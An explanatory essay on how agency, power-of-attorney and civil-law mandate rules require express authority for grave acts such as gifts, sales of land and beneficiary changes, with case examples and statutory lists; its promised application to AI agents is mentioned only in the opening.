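# Express-grant requirements for extraordinary acts in agency, corporate and fiduciary law, and their use for AI agents

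## What general authority covers and what an express grant adds

Agency law governs what happens when one person acts for another, such as a manager who hires a clerk for a shop, a broker who sells a client's house, or a lawyer who negotiates for an injured driver. Much of its difficulty comes from broadly worded grants of authority, because people who hand over their affairs rarely list every act they have in mind. Private law often presumes that a general grant leaves out certain grave acts, such as giving away the owner's property, unless the grant names them. The same difficulty now arises with AI agents, software that buys, sends or deletes things on a user's behalf.

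Suppose an owner about to spend a year abroad writes to a friend, "Manage my affairs," and he agrees. Over the following months he pays her bills, sells her house, gives some of her money to her nephew, settles her pending lawsuit, and buys her car for himself. Her letter mentions none of these five acts. Nobody would object to his paying the bills, but most people would want to know more before accepting the other four.

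In legal terms, the owner is the principal and the friend is her agent. Kleinberger (2011), in *Agency, Partnerships, and LLCs*, defines agency as a relationship in which, by mutual consent, one person undertakes to act on behalf of another and subject to that other's control. It requires no contract or pay, so a friend doing a favor qualifies. On Kleinberger's account, only a person or an organization can be an agent, so a computer program does not qualify, whatever it is called. An agent is also a fiduciary, someone who must use entrusted power for another's benefit. Kleinberger gives the example of a landowner who, before leaving on a world tour, gives a broker a power of attorney (a written document appointing an agent) to sell a property called Greenacre. The landowner specifically named the sale, while the owner in the example above named no particular act.

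### What a broad grant covers

American lawyers usually start from the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006), a non-binding summary of case law. It says that an agent has "actual authority" to act when he reasonably believes, from what the principal has conveyed to him, that she wishes him to do so.

Under Section 2.02, which Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025) reproduces, an agent has actual authority to take acts "designated or implied" in what the principal conveyed, and acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives." Both depend on how the agent reasonably understands her words and aims when he decides how to act. If he knows that she attaches a particular meaning to her words, that meaning governs. Otherwise, the standard is how a reasonable person in his position would read them in context, which includes his duty of loyalty.

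An agent has express authority for acts the principal directs and implied authority for acts that go with them. An agent told to drive a package across the country, for example, may buy gasoline on the principal's account. A business-law text from Lumen Learning explains that if only express authority counted, describing the agent's duties would take too much effort and outsiders would hesitate to deal with him. Beyond the United States, Trans-Lex's *Agent acting without or outside his authority*, a statement of principles for cross-border trade, likewise extends authority to all acts reasonably necessary for the principal's purposes, unless there are clear signs of a narrower grant.

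Implied authority may not cover every term of a routine transaction. Open Casebook adapts one of the Restatement's illustrations: Paul sends Adam to buy some first-edition books, and the seller, an old enemy of Paul's, slips in a clause sending Paul's claims over school bullying to arbitration. Adam's authority to sign a contract for books did not let him sign away Paul's right to a trial over something unrelated, so that contract does not bind Paul. A real case from 2018, *Yazedjian v. ARC Santa Catalina*, came out the same way. The court held that a tax and estate-planning attorney who signed an arbitration agreement included in a hospital admission form lacked authority to do so.

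An agent's authority depends on the size of an act as well as its subject. Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurrence in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023) used section 2.02 to explain why courts expect Congress to speak clearly before it gives a government department a decision of vast importance. In her example, a grocer who usually keeps 200 apples on hand tells a clerk to buy apples. The clerk has no actual authority to buy 1,000, although the instruction sets no limit, because a grocer who wanted such an unusual purchase would have been more direct. Likewise, a parent who hands a babysitter a credit card and says to make sure the children have fun has not approved two days at an out-of-town amusement park.

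On Barrett's reading, an extraordinary act needs better evidence of authority than an ordinary one, but that evidence can come from any source. The parent doesn't have to name the trip. Tickets left on the counter might be enough, or a mention of a $2,000 entertainment budget, or the fact that this babysitter had taken the children on such trips before.

Applying that to the absent owner gives answers that can depend on facts outside the letter. Paying bills is plainly part of managing someone's affairs. Selling the house might be, if the friend knew she had spent the spring trying to find a buyer, but surely is not if he knew she meant to come home to it. Giving money to the nephew is easier to justify if she had been paying his tuition every term. A friend acting in good faith can consider all this and still get it wrong, and he would learn that from a court only after he had acted.

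### What changes when the act must be named

An express-grant requirement shortens that inquiry. For the acts it covers, the agent needs words that name the act or the kind of act, and general words are not enough, however broad. Courts have long applied a similar rule to gifts, and one of the leading cases involved a real absent owner.

Carl von Wedel, a German national living in the United States, left for Europe with his American wife in July 1939. Fearing that war might keep him from returning, he gave his friend and lawyer Pieter Kooiman a power of attorney "to do any and all acts which I could do if personally present." The document also listed particular powers, and he added that the list was not meant to limit the general one. War came and he could not return. In 1940 Kooiman gave the wife some of von Wedel's property. The U.S. government seized it under its wartime powers over enemy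 property, and she sued to get it back.

She lost in *Von Wedel v. McGrath* (1950), where the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the power did not authorize gifts, so the property had never become hers. The court read the general words in light of the specific ones, which concerned ordinary business: collecting debts, signing checks, selling stocks, and bringing and settling lawsuits. Kooiman could therefore have settled a claim, since the document named that act. Von Wedel's disclaimer did not help, because the court read such phrases as covering only matters incidental to the listed business.

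The wife's complaint described gifts to her as a "primary object" of the document. The court never tested that claim, because it found the text neither ambiguous nor incomplete and declined to look past it. If she was right, the result is uncomfortable, since a rule meant to protect owners from their agents defeated what this owner wanted and benefited the government. Judge Goodrich concurred only because the precedents left him little choice. He wrote that the law could "make white look a pretty dark grey," since a man had said in effect that his agent could do everything and the law took him to mean much less.

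In *King v. Bankerd* (1985), the Supreme Court of Maryland considered the rule on more sympathetic facts. Howard Bankerd left his house and his estranged wife in 1968 and went west. For twelve years he paid nothing toward the mortgage, taxes or upkeep. He had given a lawyer, Arthur King, a power to "convey, grant, bargain and/or sell" the house on whatever terms King thought best. In 1977 the wife, who was nearing retirement and had kept the place up, asked King to transfer her husband's share to her. King wrote to Bankerd at hotels in Nevada and got no answer. He decided that Bankerd no longer cared about the house and might well be dead, and deeded Bankerd's interest to her for nothing. She sold the house for $62,500, and Bankerd, who was still alive, sued King.

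The court gave three reasons for refusing to find a gift power in the broad wording. First, gifts are risky for the principal. Second, an agent owes loyalty to the principal's interests, and it is hard to see how giving away her real estate serves them. Third, an owner who has decided to make a gift usually picks the recipient herself. These reasons concern both what owners mean and what could hurt them, and von Wedel's case suggests that those two considerations don't always support the same conclusion.

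The Maryland rule is also looser than one that always requires an express grant. The Supreme Court of Maryland would accept a gift power that the document expressly confers, that arises by necessary implication from the powers it does confer, or that the surrounding circumstances show the parties clearly intended. King still failed, because his evidence showed why he had made the gift but not that Bankerd had meant to allow it. A letter that Bankerd sent with the signed power spoke of outliving his wife and of further work for King on the property, which suggests that he had not given up the house. If Mrs. von Wedel had been allowed to rely on surrounding circumstances to show intent, she would at least have had a chance to prove her story.

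The car raises a further difficulty because the friend would be both seller and buyer. Under the American Law Institute's text, an agent must not deal with the principal as an adverse party in a transaction connected with the agency unless the principal consents. That consent must concern a specific transaction, or a type of transaction that one could reasonably expect in the ordinary course of the relationship, and the agent must act in good faith, deal fairly and disclose the material facts. DeMott (2015), in *Defining agency and its scope*, contrasts this with the consent that supports ordinary dealings with outsiders, which the principal gives once, in advance, and which continues to apply to everything the agent does. So a line in the letter allowing the friend to sell the car would not by itself let him sell it to himself, because authority to do a named act does not release an agent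 from the duty of loyalty.

### Three questions about the same act

Suppose the friend had no actual authority to sell the house and sold it anyway. People often confuse three questions here: whether the agent may do the act, whether the act binds the principal even if it was unauthorized, and who pays for the damage. Answering "no" to the first doesn't settle the other two.

Actual authority settles whether he may. The agent has a duty to stay within it, and breaches that duty even by an honest mistake. Whether the sale binds the owner can turn instead on apparent authority, which rests on the buyer's reasonable belief that the agent had permission, provided the buyer can trace the belief to something the principal said or did. Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025) puts the contrast neatly: both kinds of authority require a reasonable belief, the agent's in one case and the outsider's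 in the other. If the owner wrote to the buyer that her friend could sell the house, and then privately told the friend not to, he may not sell and she may still have to honor the sale. (Land often carries a further condition. Where the law requires a signed writing for the agent's authority, a sale without one normally does not bind her.)

An agent's own assurance that he has permission is a weaker basis for binding the principal. Rasmusen (2001), in *Agency Law and Contract Formation*, notes that the law is less clear when the principal's words did not create the appearance of authority. In a 1921 Alabama case, the court found apparent authority where a sales manager claimed he could sell flour without the home office's confirmation and such sales were customary in the trade. A principal can also lose the right to object through estoppel, for instance by overhearing the deal and keeping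 quiet while the outsider relies on it to his detriment.

A principal can also approve an act after the fact, which is called ratification. If the owner comes home, learns of the sale and accepts it, the law treats the friend as though he had actual authority all along. DeMott, in *Ratification*, explains that this approval must be nearly as specific as consent to self-dealing. The principal must know the material facts, and her assent must identify the conduct she is accepting. DeMott's example is *Siener v. Zeff*, a 2008 Colorado case in which a lawyer settled an injured client's claim for $25,000 without permission, cashed the check and vanished. The client recovered the same sum from the state bar's fund for cheated clients, and the other side's insurer argued that by taking the money he had ratified the settlement. The court would not find ratification without more facts, because nothing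 the client had signed indicated that taking the fund's money would approve the deal.

Ratification gives the principal something like a free option. When the owner returns, she can keep the sale if house prices have fallen or disown it if they have risen, while the buyer may have passed up other houses in the meantime. The law also limits ratification to protect the outsider from this unfairness.

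Sometimes the agent pays for the mistake. The courts ordered King to pay Bankerd $13,555.05, although King received nothing for making the transfer. But Rasmusen points out that the agent often lacks the money, has fled, or has put his assets out of reach. The loss then falls on the principal or the outsider, even though neither may have done anything very wrong. Rasmusen argues that it should generally fall on whichever of them could have prevented the mistake at lower cost.

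### Four ways to handle grave acts

Legal systems have settled on four broad positions, and most of them use more than one.

- Name the acts in advance, so that the agent may do certain grave things only under words that mention them, as American power-of-attorney statutes do with their "hot powers."
- Judge each act by an open standard, such as what the agent could reasonably think the principal wanted, and accept that nobody knows the answer for certain until a court gives it.
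- Require approval from someone other than the agent, such as a judge or the person whose property is at stake, before the act goes ahead.
- Hold the principal to what the agent did with outsiders in good faith, and treat the limits on his power as a matter between the two of them.

An express-grant requirement makes the principal responsible for naming the acts in advance. If the absent owner wants her nephew to have money while she is away, she has to write that down before she leaves. If she forgets, her agent has no authority to give it to him. This suits an owner who never considered gifts, but it is hard on one who believed, as von Wedel may have, that "any and all acts" covered them.

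## The Uniform Power of Attorney Act's list of acts needing an express grant

More than half of the American states have enacted versions of the *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2006), which lists eight acts that an agent may do only if the power of attorney expressly allows them. Making a gift is one of the eight, so in those states a statute now settles the question over which Mrs. von Wedel lost her property. The Act comes from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws (NCCUSL), a body of state-appointed lawyers that drafts model statutes for legislatures to adopt or change.

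In their official comments, the drafters justify the list by citing "the risk those acts pose to the principal's property and estate plan." An estate plan is the set of wills, trusts and named beneficiaries that determines who gets a person's property when she dies. Whitton (2007) makes the argument at greater length in *Durable Powers as an Alternative to Guardianship*. She is a law professor and was the Act's reporter, the person chiefly responsible for drafting it. She starts with a principal who can no longer monitor her agent.

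### How the list came about

Under the older common law, an agent's authority ended when the principal lost her mental capacity. The agent therefore had to stop acting just when she most needed him, and her family had to ask a court to appoint a guardian. In 1969 the Uniform Probate Code, another model statute, offered a cheaper alternative, the "durable" power of attorney, which continues after the principal loses capacity. Every state now has a statute on powers of attorney, and the 2006 Act makes a power durable unless the document provides otherwise.

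Durable powers remain in force after the principal can no longer supervise her agent. A competent principal can ask for accounts, object and dismiss the agent, but a principal with advanced dementia can do none of these things. A guardian at least answers to a court in theory, and the beneficiaries of a trust can sue the trustee. Whitton points out that most statutes on powers of attorney provide for no monitoring of the agent by anyone except the principal. She doesn't want courts to supervise every agent, because that would destroy the privacy and low cost that make durable powers useful. The principal therefore depends heavily on her agent's honesty.

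The early statutes left open what a durable power covered, and gifts were the first act that legislatures seriously addressed. Much of the pressure came from the federal estate tax, which falls on what a person owns at death. A wealthy family could save money if an agent gave away some of the principal's property while she was alive. After her death, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) would sometimes argue that the power of attorney had never authorized gifts. If so, the principal could have taken them back, and their value still belonged in her taxable estate.

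Some courts upheld such gifts by inferring authority from the facts and circumstances. Whitton cites *Estate of Pruitt v. Commissioner* (2000), where the court inferred a power to make gifts in order to carry out the dead person's intentions. In *LeCraw v. LeCraw* (1991), a Georgia court upheld a ruling that a power of attorney authorized the agents' gifts.

Alabama, Tennessee and Virginia then provided by statute that a general grant included authority to make gifts, which protected the tax savings. California, Missouri, Washington and several other states instead required express language for gifts, which protected incapacitated principals from their agents.

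Concern about abuse gradually moved the law toward the stricter approach. Dishonest agents were also exploiting principals by rewriting trusts, adding survivors to accounts and changing beneficiaries, so some states began to require express language for those acts too. In a national survey conducted before drafting began, more than 70 percent of respondents agreed that a statute should require express authority for gifts. The survey drew 371 responses from 44 jurisdictions, largely from probate and elder-law practitioners. The drafters' organization had published a model form in 1988 that let an agent give up the principal's survivor annuity under general authority. The 2006 Act requires an express grant for this.

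The list was also meant to balance rules that encourage banks and other third parties to accept powers of attorney. In the same survey, 63 percent of respondents said they occasionally had trouble getting others to accept a power of attorney, and another 17 percent said they frequently did. The Act therefore presses third parties to accept these documents and does not require them to investigate the agent. NCCUSL describes the list, the agent's legal duties and the right of relatives and others to seek court review as the safeguards that balance these rules.

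The argument for requiring an express grant is strong. Once the principal has lost capacity, she can't watch the agent, no court routinely does, and the bank doesn't have to. Her last good opportunity to decide about the most dangerous acts is when she signs the document, and a rule that requires her to mention them makes her more likely to use it.

### The eight acts

Section 201(a) lists the acts. The drafters did not state a separate harm for each one, but the dangers are fairly easy to see.

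- Creating, amending, revoking or ending a trust during the principal's lifetime. A new trust can send her property to people whom her will never mentioned, and revoking an old one can undo the provision she made for a disabled son.
- Making a gift. The principal may later need the money for her own care.
- Creating or changing rights of survivorship. If two people own a bank account with such rights, whoever lives longer takes all of it, whatever the will provides. An agent could disinherit three children by adding the fourth to the account.
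- Creating or changing a beneficiary designation, such as the name on a life insurance policy. This costs the principal nothing while she is alive, so the person who loses by it may not find out until she is dead.
- Delegating the agent's authority. The principal chose someone she trusted and could end up with someone she has never met.
- Waiving the principal's right to a joint and survivor annuity, a pension that continues for the surviving spouse. A waiver could leave a widow without an income she was counting on.
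- Exercising fiduciary powers that the principal is free to delegate. If she is the trustee of her grandchildren's trust, for example, her agent could gain control over the grandchildren's money.
- Disclaiming property, which means refusing an inheritance or something similar. The property then goes to someone else, who might be the agent.

The drafters made the final item optional because some states already let fiduciaries disclaim property under other laws. Their stated reason for requiring an express grant fits some items better than others. Using a trustee's powers, for instance, mainly puts other people's property at risk.

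Even with an express grant, the agent can't do the act if another binding document forbids it. For example, if only the creator of a trust may revoke it under its terms, the agent can't do so, even if the power of attorney expressly grants authority to revoke trusts.

### Limits on an express grant

Suppose the absent owner signs a power of attorney that expressly allows her friend to make gifts. Under Section 201(b), an agent who is not the principal's ancestor, spouse or descendant may not use his authority to create an interest in the principal's property for himself, or for anyone he has a legal duty to support, unless the document provides otherwise. So the friend can't give the owner's money to himself or his young daughter, or name her as a beneficiary of the owner's life insurance. But a husband with express authority to make gifts could continue the couple's usual annual gifts to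 the family without further wording.

Section 201(b) defines the exempt family rather crudely. It includes a son who has been out of touch for ten years but not a sister, a nephew or an unmarried partner of thirty years. Whitton reports that most people who financially exploit the elderly are close to the victim, usually relatives or caregivers, so the section exempts some of the likeliest abusers. But many principals would most like to give money to these same relatives, and a stricter rule would block a lot of ordinary generosity.

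Under Section 217, an agent with general authority over gifts can give each recipient no more than the annual federal gift tax exclusion, unless the document says otherwise. The exclusion is the amount a person can give someone each year without using any of her lifetime tax exemption. IRS (2025) kept it at $19,000 for 2026, so an agent could give a principal's three children $57,000 in total. If the principal is married and her spouse consents to "split" the gifts, so that tax law treats each of them as having made half, the limit doubles to $38,000 per child, or $114,000 in total. National Law Review's *IRS Issues 2027 Inflationary Adjustments* (2026) gives the exclusion for 2027 as $20,000, which would raise the two totals to $60,000 and $120,000.

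This formula doesn't account for the principal's wealth or limit the number of recipients. Giving three children $19,000 each every year would use up $285,000 in five years, which is 95% of her savings if she has $300,000 but about 1.4% if she has $20 million.

For that reason, the cap isn't enough on its own. Section 217 also requires each gift to fit the principal's objectives, if the agent knows them, and otherwise to serve her best interest. The agent must consider her property, her likely future needs, taxes, her eligibility for public benefits and her history of making gifts. He needs an express grant for any act on the fixed list, but once he has one for gifts, he and perhaps a court must still judge each gift on its facts.

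### What general authority includes

Under Section 201(c), an agent authorized to do "all acts that a principal could do" gets the general authority described in Sections 204 to 216, but not authority to do anything on the list. Von Wedel's wording was similarly general, so it would still not have covered gifts.

The Act is stricter than the Maryland rule in *King v. Bankerd*, which allowed evidence from outside the document. Section 201(a) requires the power of attorney itself to grant the authority expressly, so a letter to the agent or a conversation would not ordinarily be enough, even if everyone agreed about what the principal wanted.

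General authority is very broad for acts not on the list. Under Section 204, an agent with authority over real property may sell, lease, exchange or mortgage the principal's land. Other sections let an agent withdraw the principal's bank deposits, borrow against her belongings, cash in her retirement plan and trade commodity futures. Section 203 adds incidental powers to each subject, including the power to make contracts "on terms agreeable to the agent" and to settle claims for or against the principal.

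With an "all acts" power, the absent owner's friend could therefore sell her house, settle her lawsuit and invest the proceeds in commodity futures, although the document mentions none of these acts, but he would have no authority to give her nephew $50 for his birthday.

He might, however, be able to keep paying the nephew's tuition. Section 213 lets an agent maintain the usual standard of living, including university education, of people whom the principal has customarily supported, and this authority does not depend on any authority to make gifts. He could therefore be allowed to pay a $10,000 college bill for the nephew but not to give him the same amount as a graduation present.

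Section 204 allows an agent to dedicate land to public use "with or without consideration," so the agent can apparently give the public an easement or even a whole field for nothing. But because general authority is subject to the Act's list, a court might decide that such a transfer is a gift and needs an express grant.

The best explanation for treating a birthday present more strictly than the sale of a house is that the principal gets something in return for a sale. If the agent sells the house for a fair price, the principal is about as rich as before, and a suspicious relative can compare the price with what similar houses fetched. A gift has no price to check, and a change of beneficiary doesn't even take money out of the principal's accounts.

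That explanation fits futures less well, because an agent can lose a fortune through genuine trades. The drafters left such dangers mostly to the agent's duties. If the friend knew that the owner planned to come home to her house, selling it would breach his duty to act according to her reasonable expectations. But the document would still give him power over land, so a buyer reading it would see nothing wrong.

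### How states have changed the list

Twenty-six states had adopted the Act by 2019. Michigan and other states have adopted it since, and the National Notary Association reports that the District of Columbia has also adopted it. Legislatures can edit the list when they adopt the Act, and some have changed it.

The Michigan Legislature's *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2023), which took effect in July 2024, adds two acts to the list, which already includes giving away the principal's money. An agent in Michigan also needs an express grant to exercise authority over the content of the principal's electronic communications or over her financial accounts in foreign countries. The change on communications departs sharply from Section 203 of the 2006 uniform text, which treats access to the principal's messages as a routine, incidental power that comes with every general grant.

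Michigan also left disclaimers off its list, and it lets a court order supply authority that the document doesn't. Under an express-grant rule, a principal who forgot to mention gifts can't correct the document after she loses capacity, even if a gift would now help her. This is one of the rule's main drawbacks, and Michigan's second change helps with it. Whitton gives the example of a person who needs to reduce her assets to qualify for Medicaid, the public program that helps people with limited means pay for care. She also mentions gifts that reduce estate tax, although that reason now applies to fewer families, since the IRS exempts the first $15 million of the estate of anyone who dies in 2026. Whitton warns that if an agent's authority is too narrow, the family may need a guardianship, which the durable power was meant to avoid. In Michigan, the family can instead ask a judge for the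 missing authority.

Utah made a smaller change. The Utah Legislature's *Authority that requires specific grant* (2024) keeps the eight items but widens the last one to include exercising a power of appointment, the right to decide who receives certain property. The uniform text covers only disclaiming such a power. Utah's legislators probably wanted the principal to mention exercising it because doing so lets the agent choose the new owner.

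### Abuse by agents who have authority

Whitton supports the list but identifies its most serious weakness. She explains that financial abuse by agents is hard to detect and stop because the agent usually has actual authority for the transaction. The transaction is abusive because the agent has a hidden purpose, or uses the property in a way that the principal didn't expect or that harms her.

She gives two examples. In one, a mother authorizes her son to make gifts, including gifts to himself, and expects him to keep giving equal amounts to all her children or grandchildren, as she did. Once she loses capacity, he favors his own branch of the family. In the other, a mother sets up joint accounts with each of her four children and lets the eldest change the survivorship rights, in case a bank offers better interest or one of the children dies. The eldest uses that authority to cut out a sibling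 after a quarrel. Both mothers granted the power expressly and for sensible reasons, so requiring an express grant did not prevent the misuse.

An agent who lacks the listed powers but has authority over a bank account can still withdraw the money and keep it. Whitton cites a warning that even a clear ban on gifts can't prevent this. Many people who exploit the elderly do so without a power of attorney, by using the victim's bank card, diverting her pension or pressuring her into signing a deed.

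Nobody knows how common abuse by agents is. In one national survey, 53 percent of respondents had come across fewer than five cases. In another, 62 percent thought that misuse occurred in at most one percent of the situations they had handled or knew about. These figures may understate abuse, because the respondents were lawyers and victims often don't report it. Whitton notes that no one had studied whether abuse is more common when people sign powers of attorney without legal advice. The surveys also can't show whether express-grant rules reduce abuse, since they don't compare states with and without such rules.

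The list probably prevents some unauthorized acts better than others. An agent who wants to change the beneficiary of a life insurance policy normally has to send the insurer a form, and an employee who reads the power of attorney can see whether it mentions beneficiaries. But a gift may require only a check, and a bank teller can't easily tell a gift from a payment for roof repairs. In that case the list is more useful afterward, because relatives who challenge the gift can show that the power of attorney doesn't expressly authorize gifts, without having to prove what the agent was thinking or what the principal would have wanted.

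Whitton describes the list modestly, as a "safety valve" that should prompt the principal and her lawyer to think about whether to grant a dangerous power and how to limit it. The mother with four joint accounts, for example, could have allowed changes only if a child died or the money moved to another bank. This advice is much more useful to someone who has a lawyer and time to talk than to someone who signs a form alone.

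Once the principal has granted a power, her protection comes from the agent's duties and from people willing to enforce them. The agent must follow her expectations as far as he knows them and, unless the document provides otherwise, try to preserve her estate plan. Her spouse, children, heirs and caregivers are among those who may ask a court to review his conduct. But they must first find out what he did, and showing that he also benefited isn't enough to win, because the Act allows an agent to have conflicting interests if he acts carefully and in the principal's best interest.

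In a 2006 case, *In re Estate of Kurrelmeyer*, a Vermont court treated an agent's authority and her fiduciary duties as separate questions. It found that a power of attorney authorized the agent to create a trust for the principal and put his assets into it, but sent the case back for a decision on whether she had breached her fiduciary duties by doing so.

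## Civil-law mandate and the line between administration and disposition

In France, and in other places whose private law rests on a civil code, general words usually let an agent look after property, but selling or mortgaging it requires express words. If the absent owner lived in France and wrote "Manage my affairs," her friend could pay her bills and have her roof repaired, but he could not sell her house. Under the American uniform act, a power to do "all acts" includes that sale.

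### Mandate and general terms

Civil lawyers call the underlying contract "mandate." LSU's *Louisiana Mandates* gives a typical definition: a contract by which one person, the principal, confers authority on another, the mandatary, to transact one or more affairs for the principal. Civil lawyers distinguish mandate from representation, the power to act in someone else's name. A French university course (UNJF) explains that the two are closely linked but don't always go together. Parents, for example, represent a young child without a contract.

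The basic French rule is article 1988 of the Civil Code, whose original 1804 wording appears in Criminocorpus' *Le Code civil* (2023). A mandate in general terms covers only acts of administration. The agent needs an express mandate to sell or mortgage property, or to do anything else that is properly the owner's decision. An act of administration, such as collecting rent, maintains or runs property in the normal way. An act of disposition transfers, burdens or substantially changes it.

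An express power to sell does not have to name a particular sale. If the owner writes "manage all my affairs, including selling any of my land," her mandate is general because it covers everything she has, but it also contains an express power to sell. Romania's old civil code copied the French articles but required a "special" mandate for such acts. A study from Uniunea Notarilor, the Romanian notaries' union, describes this as a suspected translation error with potentially important consequences. A court could read "special" to mean that the owner must name the particular sale.

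The French government rewrote the general law of contract in an ordinance of February 10, 2016, which applies to contracts made on or after October 1 of that year. The new article 1155, as translated in French Business Law's *Article 1155 of the French Civil Code*, limits an agent whose power is defined in general terms to acts of administration and conservatory (protective) acts, such as boarding up a broken window. An agent with a specially defined power may do the acts it authorizes and whatever is incidental to them.

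The reform extended the rule's scope more than it changed its content. Article 1988 remains in force and concerns only mandate, whereas the new articles cover representation in general, whether it comes from a contract, a statute or a judge. Lemouland sees them as recognizing representation as a concept independent of mandate. But *Les incidences « sur mesure » de l'ordonnance n° 2016-131 du 10 février 2016* points out that, with few exceptions, they codify existing French rules and draw on the old articles on mandate. The absent owner's friend still can't sell the house. If he does, the sale does not bind her unless the buyer legitimately believed he had authority, under article 1156 (French Business Law, *Article 1156 of the French Civil Code*).

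### Lists in other codes

Louisiana, the American state with a civil code on the French model, has an unusually long list of acts that require express authority. Article 2996, in Justia's *Art. 2996. Authority to alienate, acquire, encumber, or lease* (2021), requires it to alienate, acquire, encumber or lease a thing, although the mandate need not describe the property. Article 2997, in Justia's *Art. 2997. Express authority required* (2011), adds gifts, accepting or refusing an inheritance, borrowing, forgiving or guaranteeing a debt, signing promissory notes, settling or arbitrating a dispute, and making health care decisions. Article 2995, in Justia's *Art. 2995. Incidental, necessary, or professional acts* (2025), now also requires an agent to have either express authority or a court's approval to limit others' reasonable contact with the principal.

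Louisiana courts apply these articles even when a mandate is broadly worded. In a 2000 Louisiana Court of Appeal case, the appellants relied on a power that let a husband perform "all and every act" concerning his wife's affairs. The court accepted that a general mandate can be very wide, but noted that the code requires express authority for certain acts.

A lender can lose its security under this rule. Best Lawyers describes *Richland State Bank v. dePingre* (2022), in which a son used his mother's power of attorney to mortgage her land and then defaulted on the loan. The bank tried to foreclose, but the mother won because the power of attorney did not specifically authorize him to mortgage her property. Later that year the Louisiana Second Circuit Court of Appeal (2022) cited the case for the point that self-dealing also needs express authority. Under the uniform act, a broad power would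 have included mortgages in general, and the mother would probably have had to argue instead about whom the loan was for.

Swiss law starts closer to an open standard. Under article 396 of the Code of Obligations (droit-bilingue.ch, *Art. 396 I. Étendue du mandat*, in French and English), the nature of the business determines the scope of a mandate unless the parties have fixed it, and the agent may do the legal acts that the business requires. The third paragraph requires a special power to settle a dispute, agree to arbitration, sign bills of exchange, sell or burden land, or make gifts. A Swiss agent hired to wind up a stamp collection can therefore sell the stamps even if the mandate doesn't expressly mention selling.

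Quebec law stays closer to French law. Under article 2135 of Quebec's Civil Code, a mandate in general terms confers only "simple administration," and anything beyond that needs an express mandate. The exception is a protection mandate, which takes effect when the principal loses capacity and may confer full administration. Quebec also defines simple administration more fully than the French code did in 1804. Létourneau (2013) notes that Quebec's new code created a separate regime for administering other people's property. Under that regime, a simple administrator preserves the property and keeps it in its ordinary use.

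Under section 49 of the German Commercial Code, a business owner can give an employee a power called Prokura, which covers every kind of transaction that running a commercial business can involve. The holder can borrow money, start lawsuits, hire and dismiss staff, and sign contracts outside the firm's usual line. But he can't sell or mortgage the firm's land, even a parking lot, unless the owner has specially given him that power. He can still buy land, because the exception covers only selling and encumbering it.

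These lists overlap most on land. Only Louisiana's list names leases and purchases of every kind. Under both Swiss and Louisiana law, an agent needs more than a general grant of authority to settle a lawsuit, while the holder of a Prokura does not.

### Why land needs express words

The uniform act leaves sales off its list of acts requiring an express grant, largely because a sale at a fair price leaves the principal as wealthy as before. Under the civil codes, the test is whether the principal will still own the property afterward. Selling a house is the owner's decision even at full value, since she may want to keep that particular house.

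The two rules were also written for different principals. Article 1988 applies to an ordinary mandate, where the principal can usually still give instructions. If the friend thinks the house should be sold, he can ask the owner for express authority with little trouble. The American act also has to work for a principal with dementia, whose house may need to be sold to pay for a nursing home when she can no longer give that authority.

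French law supports this explanation, because it reverses its own rule when the principal can no longer be asked. In a French "future protection mandate," a person appoints someone to act for her if she loses her faculties. For mandates made before a notary, French Business Law's *Article 490 of the French Civil Code* sets out an explicit exception to article 1988. Even when written in general terms, such a mandate includes every property act that a guardian could do alone or with authorization. The agent can therefore sell a rental apartment, but he needs a judge's permission to give anything away. The American position is similar, except that the principal has to decide about gifts in advance, whereas in France a judge decides when the time comes. Quebec's exception for protection mandates also supports this explanation.

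So the disagreement over land is narrower than the codes' wording suggests. The civil codes require the agent to go back to the principal while she can still give instructions, but once she can't, France and Quebec both let a suitable mandate cover sales without naming each kind of sale.

### The French decree of 2008

For a long time, French lawyers relied largely on cases and commentary to classify the many acts that count as "administration" or "disposition." A decree of December 22, 2008, classifies many of them for one field, the property of adults under court-ordered protection. It does not govern ordinary mandates, but it shows in detail how the distinction can be drawn.

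Whether an act counts as administration or disposition determines who must take part in it. France has two main forms of protection. Under *curatelle*, the protected person carries out acts of administration alone but needs her curator's help for acts of disposition, according to a ministerial answer published by the Assemblée nationale. Under *tutelle*, a guardian acts for her and generally needs a judge's authorization for acts of disposition.

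Journal officiel's *Décret no 2008-1484 du 22 décembre 2008 relatif aux actes de gestion* (2008) defines acts of administration as those that use or develop a protected person's property without abnormal risk. Acts of disposition commit the property through an important change in its content, a significant fall in its capital value or a lasting change in the person's rights over it. Under these definitions, a guardian's speculation in commodity futures would be hard to classify as administration, whereas the American act treats futures as part of general authority.

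Two annexes then classify particular acts as administration or disposition. Annex 1 is conclusive. Under it, selling a building, settling a lawsuit and changing the beneficiary of a life insurance policy are acts of disposition, whatever the amounts, while collecting income and insuring a house are acts of administration. Annex 2 sets only a starting point. An act it lists as administration can be reclassified if it has important consequences for the person's property, rights or way of life, and an act it lists as disposition can be reclassified if its consequences are slight. Under the decree, the guardian makes that judgment, at least initially.

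Sales of securities appear in both annexes. Suppose a woman's guardian sells €10,000 of carmaker shares from her €200,000 portfolio and buys government bonds with the money. Annex 2 treats this as administration because it counts sales as ordinary portfolio management if the guardian replaces what he sold. If he instead sells the entire portfolio and puts everything into one start-up, he has again replaced what he sold, but the effect on her wealth could be enormous. The sale therefore no longer counts as administration, and he should go to the judge.

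Now suppose he sells €10,000 of shares and spends the money on a new kitchen for her. He has replaced nothing, and Annex 1 lists the sale of financial instruments as disposition without exceptions. Annex 2, however, treats the sale of securities outside a portfolio as disposition unless the consequences are slight. If the woman's only investment is €300 of shares from an aunt, the guardian apparently has to go to the judge under Annex 1 but may not have to under Annex 2. The decree has no rule for such a conflict. One possible answer is that the Annex 1 entry, which cites a particular paragraph of the Civil Code, covers only sales under that paragraph, but a cautious guardian would still ask the judge.

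Under Annex 1, an ordinary lease of nine years or less is an act of administration. A farm or commercial lease, or any lease of the protected person's own home, is an act of disposition. Neither annex covers a twelve-year lease of a spare apartment, so the guardian has to apply the definitions of administration and disposition. Such a lease is probably an act of disposition, because it limits the owner's rights for a long time.

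### Categories and consequences

Critics of the distinction can point to the decree itself, because whether an act is "normal" depends on how much property there is and what it is for. Selling one apartment matters much less to a landlord who owns two hundred than to a widow who owns only one. Selling timber is routine in a commercial forest but could ruin a private garden. Even the conclusive annex classifies sales of furniture and other movable property partly by value and partly by whether the items make up a large share of the person's estate according to the inventory. Selling the same €5,000 painting could therefore count as administration for one person and disposition for another.

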